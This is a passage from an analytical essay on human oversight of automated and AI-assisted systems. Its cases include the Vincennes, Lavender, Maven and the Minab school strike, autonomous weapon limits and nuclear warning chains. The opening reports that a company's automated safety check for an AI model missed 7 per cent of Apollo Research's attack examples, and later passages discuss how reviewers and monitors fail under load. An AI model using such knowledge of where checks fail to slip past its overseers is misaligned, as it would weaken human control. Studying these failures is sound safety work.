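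The largest measured improvement came from adding more automation, namely Anthropic's automated check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples, and it missed 7 per cent of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own experiment suggests they are more likely to do that well if they have not already had to approve 50 harmless commands.

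## Is there time to intervene?

Even a supervisor who could spot every error would need time to do it. That time can run out in two ways.

Whether a person can intervene depends partly on speed. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, judge what it is, and act before the system's action takes effect. Suppose the operator on the hypothetical ship needs 10 seconds to notice a problem, 30 to judge it and 5 to press the button. That operator can stop a launch with a 60-second countdown but not one with a 20-second countdown. The same calculation applies to a leader who has minutes to respond to a warning of nuclear attack.

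Even when each case allows plenty of time by itself, there may also be too many cases for the reviewers to handle. A hundred cases a day at 15 minutes each take 25 hours to review, which is more than one person can do in a day.

Hiring more reviewers solves the problem of having too many decisions to review. It does little for an operator with a 20-second countdown, because ten people don't notice a mistake ten times as fast as one person.

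### The *Vincennes*, minute by minute

The crew of the *Vincennes* had more time than the operator on the hypothetical ship and still shot down an airliner. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. A US Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's recollections with the ship's data recordings. The times below are local, and those without seconds are approximate.

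| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:17 | The airliner takes off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, and the ship's radar soon detects it |
| 10:18 | A sailor looks for it in a timetable of civil flights and misses it |
| 10:19 | The ship begins sending radio warnings, most of them on a military frequency that the airliner can't receive |
| 10:20 | Someone reports an F-14 fighter over the ship's internal circuit, and the captain begins to treat the aircraft as a possible threat |
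| 10:21 | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | The aircraft comes within 20 nautical miles, and the captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | A crew member reports that the aircraft is descending, although the recordings show it climbing |
| 10:24:05 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | Two missiles leave the ship |
| 10:24:43 | The missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard |

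Fogarty found that the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first saw the aircraft as a possible threat. The captain was also commanding a gun battle during that time.

Waiting longer would have been risky. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, or more than 6 nautical miles a minute, and was about 10 nautical miles away at launch. Another minute would have brought it within 4 nautical miles, which would have been very close if it had been a fighter.

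But another minute probably would not have saved the passengers. The crew could have looked up the flight in the timetable or read its altitude off a screen in seconds, and they got both wrong with time left to check again. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. A crew can be overwhelmed even when they have minutes to decide, if other work fills that time.

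### Containing a cyber attack before anyone has read the alert

An intruder who gets into one computer with an employee's stolen password usually uses that computer to reach others. The security company CrowdStrike reported in its *2025 Global Threat Report* that criminal groups took an average of 48 minutes to do this in 2024, and that the fastest took 51 seconds. An analyst who opened an alert 30 minutes after it arrived and needed 20 minutes to understand it would be too late to stop the average intruder from reaching another computer.

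Some defenders therefore let software act first. Microsoft's Defender, a widely used security product, has a function called automatic attack disruption. It combines signals from email, user accounts and computers, and acts once they indicate with high confidence that an attack is under way. It can disable a stolen account and make other computers on the network refuse connections from a suspect computer. According to Microsoft's documentation, the security team then investigates the attack, removes what the intruder left behind and brings machines back into service. The team can also undo the containment, or exempt particular accounts and devices in advance.

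This division gives the machine the urgent step, which people can usually reverse, and leaves the slower work to people. If the software wrongly disables an accountant's login, the accountant loses a morning of work. The damage is worse if the software cuts off a server that handles a hospital's drug orders, because reconnecting it doesn't undo the hours of delay. An attacker who knows what triggers the containment might also set it off on purpose.

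### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known dispute about volume concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or another armed group. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *+972 Magazine* from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

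Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls that the magazine described the officers as a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, quote the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey, who puts the share of legitimate targets at around 90 per cent. The two figures are probably the same estimate.

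If the error rate held for all 37,000 people, the system wrongly marked 3,700 of them. Checking that a target is male catches only the errors in which the system has marked a woman. It can't rule out a man who shares a fighter's name or has been given a fighter's old phone.

The number of names did not force anyone to work this fast. At 30 minutes each, 37,000 reviews take 18,500 hours, which 100 officers working eight-hour days could finish in a little over three weeks. The war lasted far longer. If the officers' account is right, the 20-second reviews reflected a choice about how much checking to do before putting a person's life at risk.

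The Israeli army disputed the account and denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who had to examine independently whether each target met the legal and military requirements. But this rule does not show how long analysts spent on each target. Records of when each officer opened and approved each file would settle that, if the army kept them and let an outsider read them.

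### A thousand targets in a day

The United States applied similar methods on a larger scale in 2026. Its Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests how to do it, including which munitions to use.

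O'Connor reports that when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using Maven, and 13,000 within a month. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, said that AI tools did in seconds work that usually took hours or days. Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, also quotes him as saying that "the final decision is always made by a human".

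At 1,000 targets a day, one person approving them around the clock would have about 86 seconds for each. If each target needs 30 minutes of review, the total is 30,000 minutes a day, which requires about 21 reviewers on duty at all times. With eight-hour shifts, the headquarters would need about 63 people.

Some of the targets may have been reviewed earlier. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that military lawyers examine a list of fixed targets that Central Command has compiled over decades, and that people normally review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Spreading the 1,000 reviews over 48 hours would halve the number of reviewers needed at any one time.

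Sixty-three people is not many for a headquarters running a war, so careful review may have been possible with enough staff. But the Pentagon had been cutting some of the staff best suited to the job. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, cites a Bloomberg report that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. At 30 minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 500 hours. Ten people could do that in five ten-hour days, but one person working normal hours would need about three months.

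### The school at Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the bombing, roughly an hour after it began, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Other counts differ, and Iranian state media gave a total of 182.

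The Pentagon had still not published its investigation by 26 November, so most public information comes from satellite images and unnamed officials. Accounts based on these sources agree on the first part of the story. The school stood on land that once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The New York Times (2026) found from imagery that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. A satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings, but the US targeting database still listed the site as military. One analyst reportedly noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main database.

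The software gave officers a further chance to catch the mistake. Alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform warned that intelligence was out of date and needed checking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. Cohen adds in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that these sources thought the decision contributed directly to the strike.

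Maven's role is less certain. In April, Küsters and Conradie thought it increasingly certain that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had identified the school as a target while working inside Maven. Later reporting traces the error to the database instead. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list and said that AI might have caught the mistake. Bloomberg's sources, cited by EconoTimes, said that Maven recommended the site for attack on the first day and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Both accounts could be true if Maven recommended a site that people had wrongly listed years before.

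The record was wrong for about nine years, and for most of that time nobody was under time pressure, so haste did not create the error. But haste seems to have removed the last check. A reviewer with half an hour could have compared old and new images of the site or found the school's public listing online.

### What Palantir changed

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim fairly describes how the work was divided if the database was wrong before Maven read it. It is less reassuring about the process as a whole, because Erfan reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

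Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), also drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Officers also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for rechecking planned targets. Maven still can't correct the main databases by itself.

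The changes show that automation could perform the missing check. They don't prove that the old software caused the strike, since a company may add a safety feature after an accident that wasn't its fault. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions a simple version that some targeting experts favour, in which software compares each target with a public service such as Google Maps and sends anomalies to a person. But staff now have more reason to expect Maven to catch stale records, so any it misses may be even more likely to get through.

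### When nobody responds in time

If people may not respond in time, designers have to choose whether the system holds fire by default, as in the hypothetical ship's approval mode, or fires by default, as in its veto mode.

In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the US frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The *Stark* did not fire back, and 37 sailors died. We can roughly compare the defaults by using the *Stark* to represent the harm from wrongly holding fire and the *Vincennes* to represent the harm from wrongly firing.

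Let *p* be the probability that an unidentified aircraft is attacking, given that the operator hasn't responded. Holding fire then leads to 37 × *p* deaths on average, and firing leads to 290 × (1 − *p*). Firing causes fewer deaths only if *p* is above 290/327, about 89 per cent. If an attack would sink the ship and kill 300 people, the threshold falls to about 49 per cent. A navy that valued its own sailors' lives more than those of strangers would set the threshold lower still.

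For an object flying just above the waves at twice the speed of an airliner, *p* is close to 100 per cent, and firing by default makes sense. In a strait that airliners cross every day, *p* may be far below either threshold. But if the system holds fire by default, an enemy can get through by distracting or overwhelming the operator.

Holding fire on a planned strike against a building usually does much less harm, since the building will probably still be there tomorrow. The alerts before the Minab strike evidently did not stop the strike by default, because commanders could go past them. If a stale record had blocked the strike until someone rechecked it, the block would have protected the school. The same rule would also have delayed strikes on every other target with an old record, and there may have been hundreds of those on the first day of the war.

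### Approving a class of actions, or starting with a reversible one

Commanders can also save time by approving a class of actions beforehand. A navy might let its guns fire at any incoming object above a certain speed, usually with limits on area and duration. A company might let its security software disconnect any laptop but no server. This removes the wait for approval, but one mistake in describing the class leads to many mistaken actions. The person who approved the class also may not have foreseen everything it covers. For example, a pre-approved class of "Revolutionary Guard naval facilities" would have included the school.

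If the first step is reversible, a system can take it immediately while people consider the next one. Keating describes a case from the Iran war in which the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for nuclear weapons. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error, but commanders could still call off the boarding.

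Reversible steps take time and may warn an enemy. They are also useless if the other side doesn't understand them. The crew of the *Vincennes* sent repeated radio warnings before firing on an airliner. The airliner could not answer warnings sent on a frequency it couldn't receive, and the ship's crew took its silence as further evidence that it was hostile.

### More reviewers or fewer strikes

If a headquarters has more targets than its reviewers can check, it can add reviewers, divide their time differently among targets or strike more slowly. The table compares how many reviewers a headquarters would need for 1,000 targets, using invented review times.

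| Arrangement | Reviewers needed at all hours |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes on every target, all in one day | 21 |
| 5 minutes on each of 700 radars and launchers in open country, an hour on each of 300 buildings, all in one day | 15 |
| An automated check flags 100 targets, and people spend an hour on each of those, all in one day | 4 |
| 30 minutes on every target, spread over five days | 4 |

Adding reviewers costs little compared with the weapons. Half an hour of an analyst's time costs tens of dollars, while a Tomahawk cruise missile costs more than a million. But training analysts takes months, so an army has to hire them before the war. They also need their own evidence, because a second reviewer reading the same database entry would have approved the school just as readily.

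Spending longer on buildings than on launchers in the desert reduces the staff needed and focuses their attention where civilians are most likely to be. It also makes the quick reviews somewhat less accurate, so staff may miss that a launcher has moved next to a family's tent. The automated check reduces staffing further, but nobody looks at 900 of the targets. If the check uses the same data as the system that proposed the targets, it may miss that system's errors, and automation bias makes people less likely to question the targets it approves.

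A slower tempo lets the existing staff do the job properly. The risk of delay depends on the target. A mobile missile launcher may move within the hour and then fire, and an air-defence radar left alone on the first day may help shoot down a pilot on the second. A naval compound that has been on a list for years can't move, although the people inside it can leave once the war has begun. According to O'Connor, Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. This suggests that the United States would have given up surprise more than targets by starting more slowly.

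Slowing down also gives an army time to learn from its mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Cohen reports that a standard intelligence review of the Minab strike had not begun by early July. He also reports that Central Command restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders who were still choosing targets. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

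*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, proposes a fixed rule that grave civilian harm triggers a pause, an independent audit and a public account. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. A pause limited to targets with records as old as the school's would have let the rest of the campaign continue while analysts looked for other schools on the list. Pausing all strikes would be easier to enforce, but it would give the enemy time to recover and perhaps a reason to place military equipment near civilians or invent casualties.

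## Do limits set in advance count as control?

Even when nobody can intervene in time, people can decide beforehand what a system may attack, where and for how long. A ship's crew does this when it sets the firing conditions for a gun like the Phalanx. Wood considers control over such rules sufficient. Others think control has to include some way of reacting to what happens after launch.

### Tracking and tracing

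Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give a philosophical account of how people can control a machine from a distance. They start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose fear of open spaces stops him from rescuing someone in the street fails the first condition, because even an excellent reason would not get him outside. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fails the second condition, because those reasons are somebody else's.

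Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply these tests to people and machines acting together. They call the resulting conditions tracking and tracing, and consider both necessary for meaningful human control.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If the facts changed in a way that mattered to the people who hold those reasons, the system would behave differently. A system can give good results for a long time without meeting this condition. For example, one program seemed to have learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs. But it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

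Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be in control when the harm occurs. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to steer properly but is responsible for the crash because of the earlier decision to drink.

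The same person has to understand both what the weapon can do and that they are responsible for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, even if everyone means well.

Meeting both conditions does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may meet both, and would then clearly be guilty.

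### A weapon that searches for vehicles

Suppose an army launches a drone to destroy a column of tanks in a desert. The drone flies over a set area, searches for the heat of large engines and attacks what it finds without further human approval.

By itself, the drone fails the tracking condition. The commander wants to attack these vehicles because they are enemy tanks, but the drone responds only to heat, which is not a reliable sign of an enemy. If the vehicles were lorries full of refugees, the commander would want to spare them, but the drone would still attack.

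The commander, however, chooses where the drone searches. If scouts have found only tanks in one stretch of desert, the commander can confine the drone to it, and there a hot engine does indicate a tank. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could remain under meaningful control if it had a lane that cyclists could not enter.

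The arrangement works only while the lane stays closed. If refugees drive into the area an hour after launch, the commander has a new reason to hold fire, but the drone does not respond to it. Limits set in advance can therefore fit a weapon's behavior to the facts at launch, but the weapon will adjust to later changes only if it can detect them or someone can still contact it.

To satisfy the tracing condition, the commander must know that the drone reacts to any large engine and accept responsibility for whatever it hits. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) warns that testing could undermine this knowledge. If engineers tested a heat-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles, they might tell commanders that it attacks only armoured vehicles.

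Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that official procedures are enough to give commanders the understanding they need. They conclude that weapons of the kind available in 2018 would not be under meaningful control if they could start attacks without supervision in an unpredictable environment, but they allow that better weapons, training and restrictions could change that.

### What a commander can limit

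Article 36 distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply it to a "what". A gunner chooses the place and time, while someone who lays a mine or launches the desert drone chooses a kind of target, and sensor readings determine the place and time. The commander can narrow the possibilities in several ways.

| Limit | On the desert drone | What could still go wrong |
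|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Large, hot engines in vehicles with tracks | An excavator matches |
| Area | 4 square kilometres | Civilians drive in after launch |
| Duration | 30 minutes | A tank crew surrenders during that time |
| Number of attacks | Two | Both hit the wrong vehicle |
| Conditions for aborting | The drone turns back if an operator recalls it or if it detects more than ten matches | The enemy jams the recall signal, or the only match is a civilian vehicle |

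Armed forces have their own reasons to want limits. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that commanders will not confidently use a system in battle unless they can limit what it may do and against which targets.

A target profile only approximates what the user intends to hit. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than 10 kilograms, so a soldier, a child or a goat could set it off. An anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150 kilograms, which spares most people on foot but not a family in a car. Narrowing the profile would protect more bystanders, but the weapon would miss more of its intended targets.

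The army could instead program exceptions, such as "do not fire near an ambulance". Article 36 is wary of this because the law presumes that people are civilians unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas a list of exceptions protects only the people the sensors recognise. A commander who trusts the list may also launch the weapon in places they would otherwise avoid. Article 36 is less concerned about a ship's gun that stops when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, as long as the crew does not supervise the gun less as a result.

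A badly designed limit can even hasten an attack. Lena Trabucco, also writing for the Modern War Institute, imagines a drone that is allowed to strike in remote areas. It finds enemy fighters in a vehicle, predicts that they will reach a residential area in 15 seconds and requests approval from its operators. With one second left and no answer, it fires, killing six non-combatants. Trabucco uses the story to argue that designers and planners also exercise control, long before the operator does. But the planner's limit in her story acts as a deadline for firing. The planner also needed to specify that the drone should hold fire if nobody answered.

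### How many wrong matches to expect

A commander can estimate how many civilian vehicles a weapon will mistake for targets by multiplying the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre by the area in square kilometres and by the false-match rate (the share of civilian vehicles that the weapon wrongly matches). With 20 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, an area of 4 square kilometres and a false-match rate of 1 per cent, the estimate is 20 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.8 vehicles.

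If the area is ten times larger, the expected number is 8. The sides of a square area only need to be about three times longer for this, since a square of 4 square kilometres has sides of 2 kilometres and a square of 40 square kilometres has sides of about 6.3 kilometres.

Even an average of 0.8 wrong matches means about a 55 per cent chance of at least one, if the errors are independent. In the larger area, at least one is almost certain.

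A longer mission has a similar effect if there is traffic. If 40 new civilian vehicles enter the smaller area every hour, the drone examines 320 vehicles in six hours instead of the original 80, and the expected number of wrong matches rises to 3.2.

Limiting a drone to one attack means it can make at most one wrong strike, but does not make that strike likely to be right. Suppose the drone recognises all four tanks in an area, then attacks at random one of the vehicles it has identified as tanks. Its chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is about one in seven in the smaller area and about two in three in the larger area with the same four tanks.

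The false-match rate is the least reliable of the three numbers. The army measures it in trials, and it may be far higher on a road with different traffic, as with the buses that looked like rocket launchers. The abort condition offers some protection. If the commander expects four tanks and perhaps one false match, and the drone detects 30 matches, the commander was wrong about the area and the drone should turn back.

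### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that no single rule about advance limits suits every weapon. They reject a ban on all automatic fire because it would cover rocket interceptors that hardly anyone objects to. They also reject a Dutch government position that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack, because it leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch.

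They want human control to prevent unlawful harm when the weapon errs, ensure somebody is accountable, and leave decisions about people's lives to moral agents. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates, and how it works. A weapon that learns, flies in a swarm, or searches for a long time needs more. Israel's Harpy NG, for example, can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours.

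The table combines these proposals with the numbered levels from an earlier report, Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*

| Level | Arrangement | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person approves | By exception, for targets that people identified during planning, or in places such as deserts and the high seas where no civilians are present |
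| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto | By exception, for defence against objects such as rockets |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Not compatible with meaningful human control |

States would have to agree on each exception, and any use they had not agreed on would fall under levels 1 and 2. This default is stricter than the ICRC's, which would allow autonomous weapons outside its prohibitions, subject to restrictions.

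Without somebody supervising it, the desert drone is at level 5, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject it despite its limits. They call this arrangement "boxed autonomy" and consider it insufficient unless the limits are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the target.

Amoroso and Tamburrini illustrate this with guided missiles. Suppose a person fires several missiles at a line of tanks, and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They count this as level 1, because the person chose the line. But the British Brimstone missile can also search for targets within a "kill box" that its operator marks out. The operator must believe the box contains targets, but the missile selects them. Amoroso and Tamburrini regard this as a borderline case and would not make an exception for it. An early Brimstone that worked only this way was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan,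 so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

The kill box and the line of tanks differ only in degree, and the two attacks would be almost identical if the operator drew the box tightly around the tanks. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore accept that limits set in advance can amount to control, and disagree with Wood mainly about how tight they must be. Their preference for level 2 over level 3 is harder to defend, because an operator can choose the top item on a list as thoughtlessly as they can approve a single suggestion.

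### Building intent into the software

In May 2026, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University proposed building the commander's wishes into the software. *Synthesized Command & Control*, their article in Breaking Defense, argues that human approval comes too late if it covers only the final strike, while approving every step gives up the speed that makes AI attractive. They want human guidance to shape each automated decision from the start.

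Their model borrows from signal processing and sorts a system's behaviour by how quickly it changes. Low frequencies represent lasting features such as the mission's purpose and policy limits, while high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting then strengthens or weakens each frequency, as a stereo's tone controls adjust bass and treble. In their notation, A(*f*) is the system's own activity at each frequency *f*, W(*f*) is the weighting, and S(*f*) is the resulting behaviour.

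On the desert drone, the weighting could keep the aim of destroying the tank column and reduce the drone's freedom to pursue anything else. Unlike a fixed box, the weighting could also change during the flight, so the drone might become more cautious if it detected unexpected traffic. A person could still be involved, and a related essay from INSS, the university's strategic studies institute, presents the model as a way to combine human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop arrangements with other kinds of human influence.

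The proposal is only an outline. The article reports no tests and does not explain how engineers would assign a frequency to a decision. Speed of change is also a poor guide to moral importance, because a filter that weakened quick reactions might suppress a turn away from a bus that has just appeared. Weights suit aims that commanders may trade against each other. The ban on attacking civilians is not such an aim, so it would have to be one of the model's fixed constraints.

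Annett and Giordano say that commanders should also be responsible for how the system is configured. To meet the tracing condition, a commander would then have to understand the weighting well enough to predict its effects. If only the engineers understand it, the gap between programmers and commanders reappears.

### Not knowing which target, when or where

Tighter limits reduce the ignorance that the ICRC objects to, but users still do not know exactly what an autonomous weapon will strike, when or where. The ICRC adds that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions by themselves, because attackers must do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If another available weapon would let attackers intervene and so reduce the harm to civilians, the law may require them to use it.

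Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* likewise holds that earlier human input "cannot substitute" for control during use. It suggests that armed forces may have to design autonomous systems to work at human speed.

Defenders of advance limits can reply that users of some older weapons know just as little about what they will hit. A sailor who lays a naval mine does not know which ship will set it off, or when. If limits set in advance can never amount to control, then navies have been using mines without control for more than a century.

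But states set conditions on those weapons. In 1907 they agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter smaller explosives over an area, exempts some weapons that find their own targets. To qualify, a weapon must contain fewer than ten of these explosives, each designed to engage a single object and equipped with electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

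These precedents support weapons that find their own targets, but only within strict limits. They also show that weapons have not always been ruled out when the user did not know the exact target.

### Are limits like orders to soldiers?

A commander who orders a platoon to ambush military traffic on a road tonight does not know which vehicles will come, or when. We would still say the commander has considerable control over the attack. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, points out that commanders may have only probabilistic control over the results of their orders. By his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. A commander could meet this definition with either a drone or a platoon.

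Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the commander must be confident that the real situation resembles the expected one. That applies to both soldiers and drones, but soldiers usually cope better when the situation is different. If a school bus came down the road, most soldiers under orders to fire on any vehicle would let it pass or radio for instructions, because they know what the order is for. A drone has only the conditions it was given. It may also make mistakes that no soldier would. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite tests in which researchers got recognition software to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles.

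Responsibility also differs. A court can try a soldier who deliberately fires on the bus, along with whoever gave the order, but if a drone fires on it, the court can try only the people who built, approved or launched the drone.

Soldiers are not always safer than a drone. A frightened platoon may fire on the bus anyway or chase a vehicle into the next village, whereas a drone that works properly will stay within its 4 square kilometres.

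A more capable weapon might follow orders as reliably as a drone and also understand their purpose as a soldier would. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction". Such a weapon might work out that nobody wanted it to attack a school bus. But the ministry expected that its individual actions might be unpredictable, which would make it harder for a commander to know beforehand what an order would lead to.

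The comparison with soldiers works best when an order leaves little to judge. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that responds to the sound, shape and course of one type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match. An order to attack any such submarine in a closed area during the next hour would have much the same result whether a commander gave it to a crew or programmed it into a weapon. An order to keep enemy fighters out of a town leaves more to judge, so the result would depend on whether soldiers or a weapon carried it out.

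## Is a final human decision enough when machines prepare it?

An order to launch nuclear weapons requires more judgment than almost any other, and even governments that agree on little else agree that a person should give it. Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make that decision. But computers help to detect attacks, carry messages and draw up plans, so a leader may make the final decision knowing only what the machines have supplied.

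### From sensor to order

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. To launch on warning, meaning to fire its land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, the United States would have to get from the second row of this simplified table to the last within that half-hour.

| Step | What people do | How a machine can shape the decision |
|---|---|---|
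| Preparation | Planners write strike options, and analysts report on the other side's forces | Software suggests targets or summarises intelligence |
| Detection | Crews monitor satellites that sense the heat of rocket engines, and radars that track missiles in flight | Software classifies some signals as missiles and discards others |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real | Software merges the data and attaches a level of confidence |
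| Briefing | Staff present the warning and the options to the president | Software ranks the options or leaves some out |
| Decision | The president chooses | No direct role, but everything the president knows has come through the earlier steps |
| Order and launch | Staff confirm that the order is genuine and send it, and crews carry it out | Software checks and routes the message |

If detection and assessment take five minutes, the briefing another five, and the order and launch ten, the president has at most ten minutes to decide. Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that in some other crises, leaders would have days or weeks to make nuclear decisions.

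Lin describes a chain with no people in it until the end. Software processes the satellite and radar data, concludes that an attack is under way and gives the leader a high-confidence recommendation. This technically keeps a human in the loop, but the leader has nothing to compare the recommendation with. Automation bias would make the recommendation even harder to reject.

The wording of a single alert can also influence the decision. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, imagine software that detects signs of missile fuelling. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more information. If it reports "preparing to launch", it has added a conclusion about the other side's intent, which the analyst may not realise is a guess.

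Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, is just as concerned about systems outside the nuclear chain. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state meant to put AI directly into its formal launch procedures, but he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. An intelligence summary written with a chatbot for another purpose could end up in a nuclear briefing, and the leader might never learn that AI had helped write it.

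### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. According to Depp and Scharre, he doubted it because five missiles were suspiciously few and the early-warning radars had not picked them up. He reported a malfunction. Soviet investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm.

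Petrov had no power to launch anything. If he had reported an attack instead, a rule that only the Soviet leadership could order a launch would still have worked as written. But the leaders would have had only a few minutes to decide, based on a false warning that an experienced officer had endorsed. A separate radar network and an officer willing to reject the warning on his screen protected them better, and an approval rule doesn't require either of these.

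Petrov's reasons were good but not conclusive. Radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, several minutes after launch, so the lack of a radar detection was at first only weak evidence of a false alarm. An enemy might also have begun an attack with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. Petrov later said he had been far from certain. The nuclear researcher Pavel Podvig doubts that Petrov alone prevented a war, since officers above him would also have looked for confirmation.

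Depp and Scharre take the incident as an example of the contextual understanding that machines often lack. That is fair. A programmer could have written a rule to distrust any attack of fewer than ten missiles, but it is difficult to think of every such rule beforehand.

A different weakness appeared in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer and the displays showed a massive Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI merging all the warning data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because a realistic tape contains the same signals a real attack would produce. American officers discovered the error by checking directly with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing. An AI with its own connection to those sites might have discovered it too, and an officer who could see only the affected displays probably would not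 have. In this case, access to a second source mattered more than whether a person or a machine judged the warning.

### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's July 2026 factsheet, *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, collects the public commitments to human control. The American commitments, two of which were made jointly with other countries, cover different parts of the process for using nuclear weapons.

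| Commitment | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Joint paper by the United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "Human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
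| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of" the president's decisions on nuclear use |
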